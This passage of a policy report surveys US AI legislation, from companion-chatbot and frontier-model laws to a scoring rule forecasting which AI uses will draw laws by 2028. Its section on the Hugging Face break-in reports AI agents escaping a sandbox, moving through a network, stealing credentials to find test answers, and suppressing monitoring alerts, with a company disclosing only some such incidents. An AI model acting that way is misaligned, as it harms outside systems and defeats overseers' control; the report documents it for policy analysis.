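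More exposures followed while the bill was pending. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The same month Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The parents of both boys testified at a Senate hearing in September, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on October 13.

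On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could show that the chatbots were not likely to cause certain harms. Technology companies had lobbied hard against it. Regan found the same kind of dilution in earlier privacy laws.

New York had enacted a law a few months before California did, and similar laws spread quickly in 2026. Brennen counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots or similar products by July, six in states that Democrats controlled and eight in states that Republicans controlled. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 in all, including New York's and California's, probably because they define the product more narrowly. Three of the 12 are in force and the rest take effect in 2027. The laws have much in common, including disclosure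 requirements, protections for minors and a bar on bots that pose as licensed professionals. The parties disagree mainly over age checks and parental controls, which Republicans tend to want stronger.

Trump's order may have steered legislators toward this subject by exempting state laws on child safety. Brennen notes that the subject would probably have drawn attention anyway.

State attorneys general have sued without waiting for the new statutes. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Florida's suit accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing its risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suits mostly enforce older laws against deceptive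 business practices.

### Frontier models: laws before any large incident

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Three states have enacted laws regulating the companies that develop them, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California enacted Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess the risk of catastrophe and report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that also requires yearly audits by outside experts starting in 2028.

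When California and New York passed their frontier model laws, no such model had caused a large public disaster. Legislators acted on predictions, as Congress had with Total Information Awareness.

California's AI law came from one persistent legislator, State Senator Scott Wiener. His first bill passed the legislature in 2024 and attracted national attention, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then commissioned a report from AI experts, who warned in June 2025 of "irreversible harms" and proposed transparency rules. Wiener's second bill followed that advice, and the legislature softened it to overcome industry resistance, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

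Pressure from Washington may have helped in New York. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban from a spending bill on July 1. Brennen and colleagues think that attempt "kick-started" several efforts in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. The bill's sponsors had introduced it in March, two months before the House voted for the ban, so the threat could at most have sped it up. The threat resembled an expiry date in that legislators who waited might have lost the power to act.

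The industry was also divided over SB 53, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, endorsed and other companies and trade groups opposed. According to Engine, OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this kind but supported the one in Illinois, and it described a few large states setting a national standard as a kind of reverse federalism. A developer that already writes safety reports gives up little under a law that requires them, and it may prefer one state's rule to fifty different ones.

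This explains why the laws passed and why they are mild. A company can still train and release any model, provided that it publishes its plans and reports serious incidents. These laws restrict only weakly by the test used for plate readers, which is whether a technology's users can do less after the law than before.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The first large incident occurred in July 2026, and California's law did not cover it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block this. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines inside OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,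 partly with stolen credentials, to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on July 16. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, but only if it killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm. KQED reports that the law also excludes safety tests of the kind OpenAI was running. Even if OpenAI had reported the attack to the state, the report would not have gone to the public.

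By this report's definitions, this was a scandal but not a leak, because both companies disclosed it themselves. The response so far has been enforcement, bills and executive action.

Enforcement came mainly from the states. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama then subpoenaed the company (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued.

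According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. He wants court orders to change how the company works, the surrender of any profits from the conduct and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

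None of those legal tools was written for AI, and the suit is not based on SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. A judge has not yet ruled on whether the way a company tests its software can make it a public nuisance.

The federal government has also used existing law to demand information from AI companies. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke out of test environments and entered other organizations' systems. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

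In Europe, the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers since August 2, 2026. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests, which would leave the same gap as in California's law.

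A House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models was public by July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Its sponsors are very unlikely to have drafted it from scratch that quickly. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, tried to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill already under discussion (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

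The break-in was not the only cause. Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a safety bill in September. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears of uncontrollable AI had largely motivated the bill. That report relied on unnamed people close to the talks, but a resignation, unlike a server breach, involves a person who can explain what is wrong.

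*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a House caucus on AI safety formed on November 19 with 26 members, seven of them Republicans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that existed by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act with sponsors from both parties. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and Schiff's would require approval before any advanced model is released. None would override stronger state laws, although a year earlier the president and leading Republicans had wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

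The SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Because this is executive action, a president can reverse it without Congress.

Four and a half months is too short to call the legislative response a failure. The Take It Down Act took 19 months, and the USA FREEDOM Act came two years after Snowden's disclosures. The record so far matches the plate reader backlash of 2026, in which officials who could act alone moved first.

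### Wide reach, few specific rules

Some uses of AI have affected large numbers of people for years, but few laws set rules for the software itself, such as requirements for testing, notice, or a right to have a person review the result. General law still applies, so an employer that discriminates breaks civil rights law whether a manager or a program made the choice.

**Job and tenant screening.** New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in hiring and other job decisions. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, housing and medical care. Legislators postponed it to mid-2026, and a working group convened by the governor then proposed replacing it, according to *State Spotlight* (2026), a study of Colorado's AI bills. The legislature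 sharply cut back the law before its main requirements took effect.

Dozens of similar "comprehensive" bills failed in other states in 2025. Brennen and colleagues attribute this partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programs, which made it harder for legislators to take up discrimination. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act gives rental applicants a right to learn about a screening report and dispute errors in it, but does not address how a program turns the report into a score.

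Benefit-fraud scoring has led to scandals, but no federal statute in the United States sets rules for it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Dutch tax officials used risk scores in pursuing thousands of parents wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. White House policy requires federal agencies to test AI that affects people's rights, but it does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and much of the welfare system. The people affected are mostly poor, which fits Murphy's argument about whose privacy gets protected.

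**Insurance claims.** States including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington enacted at least six laws in the first half of 2026 to restrict how health insurers use AI, according to Brennen. California had already required in 2024 that a doctor or other licensed professional make the final decision when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. ProPublica had reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients know when an insurer denies their claims, and doctors' associations, which lobby effectively, supported them. Far fewer laws cover the use of AI in car and home insurance claims.

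**Workplace monitoring.** New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell workers that they monitor their email or internet use, but these laws do very little to limit the monitoring itself. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025.

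**Police data fusion** software joins plate scans, arrest records, social media posts and purchased data into one searchable profile. An old federal regulation says that shared criminal intelligence systems built with certain federal grants may keep information on a person only if there is reasonable suspicion. It was designed for files on suspects and is poorly suited to databases that record everyone. A 2025 California law requires police to disclose when AI has written a report, but it does not regulate searches of the combined data. Local ordinances that require approval of surveillance tools can cover this software, but few places have them.

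**Military targeting.** A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defense secretary can rewrite it. The annual defense act for 2026 includes what Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* calls "some very limited guardrails," such as a requirement that intelligence agencies track how well their AI models perform. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. No American statute followed, but this is a weak test of whether such reports lead to American laws, because the army was foreign.

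**Models inside laboratories.** Companies use their strongest models internally for months before the public sees them. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, but it doesn't let outsiders check those assessments. When KQED looked into this in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. It isn't publicly known whether the others had no failures or didn't disclose them. California's complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to notice and report problems, fails here as it did with the DEA's phone database.

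Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm that advises businesses, describes growing obligations for companies that use AI in employment, housing, finance and health care. A national company has to comply with every state's rules, but these fields are still unregulated for most of the people it screens, because they live in states without such rules.

### The four triggers applied to AI

The table gives ratings for each use of AI as of early December 2026, based on the definitions applied to the nineteen surveillance episodes. The scandal and high salience recorded for internal models date from July.

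| Use | Scandal | Leak | Salience | Scale | Organized opponents of limits | Specific law in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | No | High | Broad | Weak | Federal law and many state laws |
| Companion chatbots | Yes | Partly | High | Broad | Yes | At least a dozen states |
| Frontier models, to 2025 | No | No | Medium | Broad | Divided | Reporting laws in two states |
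| Health insurance denials | Yes | Partly | Medium | Broad | Yes, with doctors on the other side | Growing number of states |
| Job and tenant screening | Partly | No | Low | Broad | Yes | A few states and cities |
| Benefit-fraud scoring | Yes | No | Low | Broad | Agencies | Almost none |
| Workplace monitoring | No | No | Low | Broad | Yes | Notice rules in a few states |
| Police data fusion | Partly | No | Low | Broad | Yes | Almost none |
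| Military targeting | Partly | Partly | Medium | Unknown | Yes | Minor provisions in defense acts |
| Models inside laboratories | Yes | No | High | Few users | Divided | Thin, through SB 53 |

Scale barely helps distinguish the uses of AI that have drawn laws from those that have not, because almost all of them are broad in scale. Leaks have played a small part. Salience is a better guide, since both uses that combined a scandal with high salience before 2026 got laws. But salience and scandal are hard to separate here, because the death or humiliation of teenagers produces both.

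Benefit-fraud scoring is the clearest example of a use of AI that caused a scandal but did not lead to a law. Michigan's errors harmed far more people than any companion chatbot is known to have harmed, and the state had to defend itself in court. But the victims did not get lasting national attention, and the agencies that used the software did not want it regulated.

The frontier-model laws show that legislators don't always need a scandal to act. Weak or divided opposition seems to explain why California passed SB 53 and Illinois passed its biometrics law better than low cost to the companies regulated. The biometrics industry was small when Illinois acted in 2008, and some AI companies sided with legislators in 2025. SB 53 costs companies little, but the Illinois law later cost Facebook a great deal.

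## Forecasting which uses of AI will escape attention

Benefit-fraud scoring, workplace monitoring, job and tenant screening, police data fusion and military targeting are the uses of AI most likely to go without a law restricting them through 2028. Each has at most about a one-in-five chance of drawing such a law, though the chance that at least one of them does is close to even. These figures combine a scoring rule based on the surveillance cases with the rate at which states have passed laws. Scores and probabilities here are this report's own estimates unless credited to someone else.

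### A scoring rule

A use of AI gets one point for each of six features, or half a point if the feature is only partly present. An observer can check all six before any law passes.

- Victims: the press has named at least one person the technology harmed, and most readers would sympathize.
- Evidence: outsiders can get records of particular uses, such as search logs, without help from an insider.
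- Object or vendor: people can photograph the thing or name the company that sells it.
- Both parties: elected officials from each party publicly want limits.
- Forced decision: a court has taken a power away, or a power or budget will expire before the forecast ends.
- Weak defenders: no agency, police group or industry is fighting limits in an organized way.

A score of three or more means that a restricting law is likely.

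Scale is not on the list because it did not help predict laws in the surveillance cases and differs little from one use of AI to another.

The list also leaves out leaks and scandals, because nobody can check for them in advance, and salience, because it can change within weeks. The first two features on the list do, however, capture what a leak or scandal leaves behind.

Each feature counts for one point, although weak defenders probably deserve more, since that feature showed the clearest pattern in the nineteen episodes. The 1986 email law passed with a score of only 2, for support in both parties and weak defenders. Doubling the points for weak defenders would fix that case, but changing the weights after every miss would make the rule fit past cases better without improving its forecasts.

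### How the rule does on past cases

The table applies the rule to six past dates, using what the public knew at the time. Each forecast runs to the end of the second calendar year after its date, so one made now would run to the end of 2028. A "yes" requires Congress or at least five states to pass a restricting law.

| Moment | Victims | Evidence | Object or vendor | Both parties | Forced decision | Weak defenders | Score | Restricting law in time? |
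|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police drones, end of 2012 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3½ | Yes, 13 states |
| NSA phone records, May 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes, Congress |
| Hemisphere, end of 2013 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ | No |
| Face recognition, end of 2018 | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2 | No, four states |
| Plate readers, end of 2020 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Almost certainly not |
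| Plate readers, August 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Open until the end of 2028 |

The NSA program is the case the rule clearly missed. In May 2013 it scored 1 because it had an expiry date but met none of the other criteria. The public could not prove that it existed. By the end of July, a court order had been published, a phone company had been named, and 205 House members from both parties had voted to cut off the program's funding, which raised its score to 4. The score can be updated after a leak, but the rule can't be used to predict one.

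The forecast for face recognition would have been a second miss if a fifth state had limited police use of it. California, Washington State, Vermont and Massachusetts all did so in 2019 or 2020, some of them narrowly. The rule also does not count city bans, which were the most visible response to the technology.

The August 2026 forecast has started badly. California's legislature let its license plate reader bill die that month, though the cameras had four of the six features. They did not have weak defenders there, since police groups fought the bill. The forecast fails only if fewer than five states act by the end of 2028.

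The rule got four of the five settled cases right. Always predicting "no law" would have got three, so the rule's whole advantage is the drone case. The features came from these same cases, the cutoff of three was set after scoring, and whoever scores the cases knows how each one ended. With six features and five settled cases, we should expect the rule to fit fairly well.

The AI laws passed so far are a slightly fairer test, because the features came from the surveillance cases. When Senators Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, sexual deepfakes scored 4, for named victims, pictures as evidence, support in both parties and hardly any defenders. The act became law within a year. Frontier models at the end of 2024 scored about 1½, for well-known vendors and a divided industry. Three states have since passed laws on them, fewer than the five required, so the rule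 was technically right. But few people would say that frontier models escaped attention, and a threshold of five states will sometimes miss activity in a few large ones.

### How often five states act

Scoring a forecast requires a base rate, meaning how often such laws pass in general. At the 2025 pace of three plate reader laws a year, states would pass six in two years on average.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. With an average of λ laws over the period, the probability of five or more is

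P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

For λ = 6, the bracket is 115 and e^(−6) is about 0.00248. Their product is 0.285, so the chance of at least five laws is about 71 percent.

| Laws per year | Expected in two years | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 37% |
| 3 | 6 | 71% |
| 4 | 8 | 90% |

The result depends heavily on the rate, and rates can change quickly. NCSL's count, as State of Surveillance reports it, implies that 20 states had a plate reader statute at the end of 2024, after roughly 27 years of use. At that rate, about three every four years, the chance of five new ones in 2025 and 2026 would have been only 2 percent, but eight states passed their first statute in those two years.

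State laws are also not independent. Legislators copy one another's bills, and more legislatures meet in odd-numbered years. This clustering makes the Poisson probabilities too close to 0 or 100 percent. If the rate for some technology is equally likely to be one or five laws a year, the average is still three, but the chance of five or more laws in two years drops from 71 to 51 percent.

Because laws cluster after scandals, a quiet technology is more likely to attract several laws in a short time than its usual rate suggests. Suppose states normally pass one law on it every two years, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a scandal that raises the rate to four a year. The chance of five or more laws in two years is then 0.9 × 0.4 percent plus 0.1 × 90 percent, or about 9 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the scandal. Forecasting whether a quiet use of AI will get a law therefore mostly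 means estimating how likely a scandal is and whether it would lead to legislation. The six features help with the second estimate.

### Eight forecasts

| Use of AI | Victims | Evidence | Object or vendor | Both parties | Forced decision | Weak defenders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| License plate readers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
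| Models inside laboratories | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 3 |
| Police data fusion | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| Job and tenant screening | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Benefit-fraud scoring | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Military targeting | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Workplace monitoring | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Each of the eight forecasts is about whether Congress or at least five states will enact a restrictive law of the kind described below by December 31, 2028. Only laws enacted after December 5, 2026 count, and each state counts once. Amendments that tighten older laws count, but executive orders, court rulings, city ordinances, study groups and rules that require only notice do not.

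| Use of AI | What the law must do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Restrict what the chatbot may do, for example with minors | 97% |
| License plate readers | Limit how police collect, search, keep or share plate data | 95% |
| Models inside laboratories | Limit how developers test or use models before release | 40% |
| Military targeting | Limit the use of AI to select targets (Congress only) | 20% |
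| Police data fusion | Require suspicion or a warrant to search combined police data | 15% |
| Job and tenant screening | Require bias testing, or a human decision on request | 15% |
| Workplace monitoring | Limit the monitoring itself, or bar firing by software alone | 10% |
| Benefit-fraud scoring | Require testing or human review before an accusation | 8% |

Companion chatbots and plate readers are included mainly for contrast, since states are already passing laws on both. Legislators have reasons to return to plate readers in 2027. EFF published a legislative agenda for the states in October, which gives sponsors a ready proposal. In Utah, which has had a plate reader law since 2013, lawmakers of both parties want new rules, according to DeFlock The USA's *Utah’s Bipartisan Push for License Plate Reader Oversight* (2026). Congress is less likely to act than the states, with perhaps a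 25 percent chance that it restricts plate readers by the end of 2028.

Models inside laboratories are the most uncertain case. In June 2026 they would have scored about 1, but the break-in at Hugging Face raised their score within weeks, much as Snowden's leak did for phone records. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute have all disclosed containment failures. Three serious bills are before Congress, but the president would have to sign one, and outsiders still know only what the companies and a few investigators have told them.

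States cannot regulate military targeting, but it gets a higher probability than its score alone would justify because Congress passes a defense bill every year, so critics will have at least two chances to add a limit.

The people affected by the other four uses rarely find out. A rejected job applicant usually cannot tell whether software made the decision. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday over such rejections has given the issue a named plaintiff but has drawn little public attention. Discrimination has also become a partisan subject, so support from both parties is unlikely. Anger at plate readers could bring scrutiny to police data fusion, but a law that covers only plate scans would leave the combined profiles unregulated.

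Benefit-fraud scoring ranks last because Michigan's false accusations led to years of litigation but no wave of state laws, and another scandal of the same kind would probably not lead to one either. A federal court ruling that agencies could not accuse people on the basis of a score alone might do more, because agencies would then need a statute to continue, as prosecutors did after *Berger*. After such a ruling, the estimate should rise to perhaps 30 percent.

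If the five low forecasts were independent, the chance that at least one is wrong would be about 52 percent. They are probably linked, since a general turn against AI would raise all five, so the true chance is somewhat lower.

### Unpredictable triggers

Nobody foresaw Snowden's leaks, and one brave employee could overturn any of these estimates, so none of the low probabilities is near zero. A forecaster who cannot predict single events may still be able to predict how often they happen, as insurers do with house fires.

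The evidence on how often to expect AI scandals is poor. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) extended the trend in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor from January 2018 to October 2024 data. By 2030, the world would have more than 2,500 incidents a month in the worst case and fewer than in 2024 in the best case, a range too wide to give much guidance.

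The monitor also builds its count from news reports, so it records the harms that journalists have noticed. A surge in chatbot incidents would appear in it long before a surge in wrongly rejected tenants. The score is more useful here because it depends on whether anyone could prove that a harm happened and whether someone would then oppose a law, not on the number of incidents.

### Broad laws and unnoticed uses

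A second objection is that a use without its own law may still fall under a general one, as biased hiring software falls under civil rights law. If general laws work, forecasting which uses will get specific laws won't show which uses will go unregulated.

For *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to record which sectors and risks each of 684 federal documents on AI covered, including bills that never passed. To find gaps, they compared the results with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector was. The experts' median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of 24 risks, yet only 20 percent of the documents on fraud and scams mentioned that sector. Health care also received much less coverage than its rating would suggest.

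Hung and colleagues caution that these sectors are heavily regulated anyway, and that their sample leaves out general laws. Still, the pattern they found resembles the one in the surveillance cases. Coverage was thin where harm is indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible, and in such cases there is often no named victim or vendor. Only nine documents mentioned risks from interactions among many AI agents, and only one discussed them in detail. The sample ends in January 2026, six months before hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

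However, a sector can get attention in documents without being restricted. National security appeared in 415 of the 684 documents, more than any other sector, and 68 percent of those 415 discussed it in detail, yet Congress has placed very few limits on military AI.

Whether a broad law protects anyone depends largely on enforcement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in 2024 for *Governing rapid technological change*. The experts agreed that the durability of AI rules would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical detail. The panel was small and included few people from industry, but the contrast between the Texas and Illinois biometrics laws supports its conclusion.

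Legislators can also weaken or postpone broad laws before they take effect, as they did in Colorado and the EU. A general law therefore helps only partly with job screening, where applicants can sue if they learn what happened, and helps little with police data fusion, because privacy statutes usually exempt the police.

### When escaping attention does no harm

Some technologies, such as the software that sorts mail by zip code, draw no laws because they need none. Hung and colleagues found that federal documents barely mention AI in hotels and restaurants, and suggest that slow adoption there may reduce the need for rules. Legislators can also misdirect their attention, as when states limited police drones but not helicopters.

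Attention may leave a technology's critics worse off, as it did after the wiretapping revelations of 2005. Opponents of police data fusion might prefer having no statute to having one written by the police who use the technology.

A low score therefore means that a law is unlikely, not that it is unnecessary. Legislative inaction is more worrying when the people affected cannot tell that the software was used on them and no existing law gives them a practical remedy. Benefit-fraud scoring and police data fusion often meet both conditions. A person accused of benefit fraud, for example, can appeal without ever learning that a program made the accusation. Workplace monitoring is less worrying in the few states that require notice, and an employee who objects can at least look for another job.

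### Other forecasts of AI law

Published forecasts mostly concern Congress and frontier models. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* asked whether a federal law would substantively regulate AI before 2026. The final crowd forecast was 1 percent, and no such law passed. The question required binding rules aimed at AI and excluded executive orders, research funding and mere definitions. The resolution terms above borrow from it. RAND's background note treated the Take It Down Act as a law on content that did not regulate AI itself. Forecasters could therefore be right that Congress would not regulate AI, even though it passed the main federal law on a harmful use of AI that year.

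Other forecasting crowds were also right about 2025. Good Judgment Open put the chance that the Senate would pass a moratorium on state AI rules at 3 percent, and the Senate removed it from the bill. But these were forecasts that nothing would happen, so someone who always said no would have scored nearly as well.

Forecasts for the following years have varied. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) shows a 35 percent forecast that a federal law, regulation or order will require safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029. By November the forecast was 25 percent, according to Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025). In mid-2026, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had 820 forecasters at 21 percent for that year alone. The estimate of 40 percent for models inside laboratories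 is higher than any of these, even though it doesn't count executive orders. It is higher mostly because of the Hugging Face break-in and the bills that followed, so a number closer to 25 percent makes more sense for readers who expect that momentum to fade.

Forecasters have also tried to estimate the effect of a shock. At a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, participants put the chance of limits on the computing power used for training by 2025 at 30 percent if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10 percent otherwise. The bar for a catastrophe was low, since a public statement of concern from one senior official of a major power was enough. About five or six people answered each question. Participants also put the chance of required reporting of large training runs by 2026 at 15 percent, and President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023. An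 executive order is less durable than a statute, and Trump revoked this one in 2025.

Predictions about state AI laws have been mixed. In Tech Policy Press' *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*, Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode expected Trump's order against state AI laws to discourage small states from acting while California and New York pushed ahead. Fewer states did enact AI laws in the first half of 2026, but laws on companion chatbots spread through small states of both parties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, expects more state activity in 2027 (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). It highlights safety guardrails, chatbots, children's online safety, watermarks and digital replicas, but not hiring, benefits or policing.

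Prediction markets have the same gap. Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* comes closest to forecasting legislation by use of AI, but it is a play-money market, and its traders were still arguing about what would count as a law with "risk categories". None of these forecasts covers tenant screening or benefit-fraud scoring. People write forecasting questions about subjects already in the news, so forecasters will usually also have missed the uses of AI that legislators overlook.
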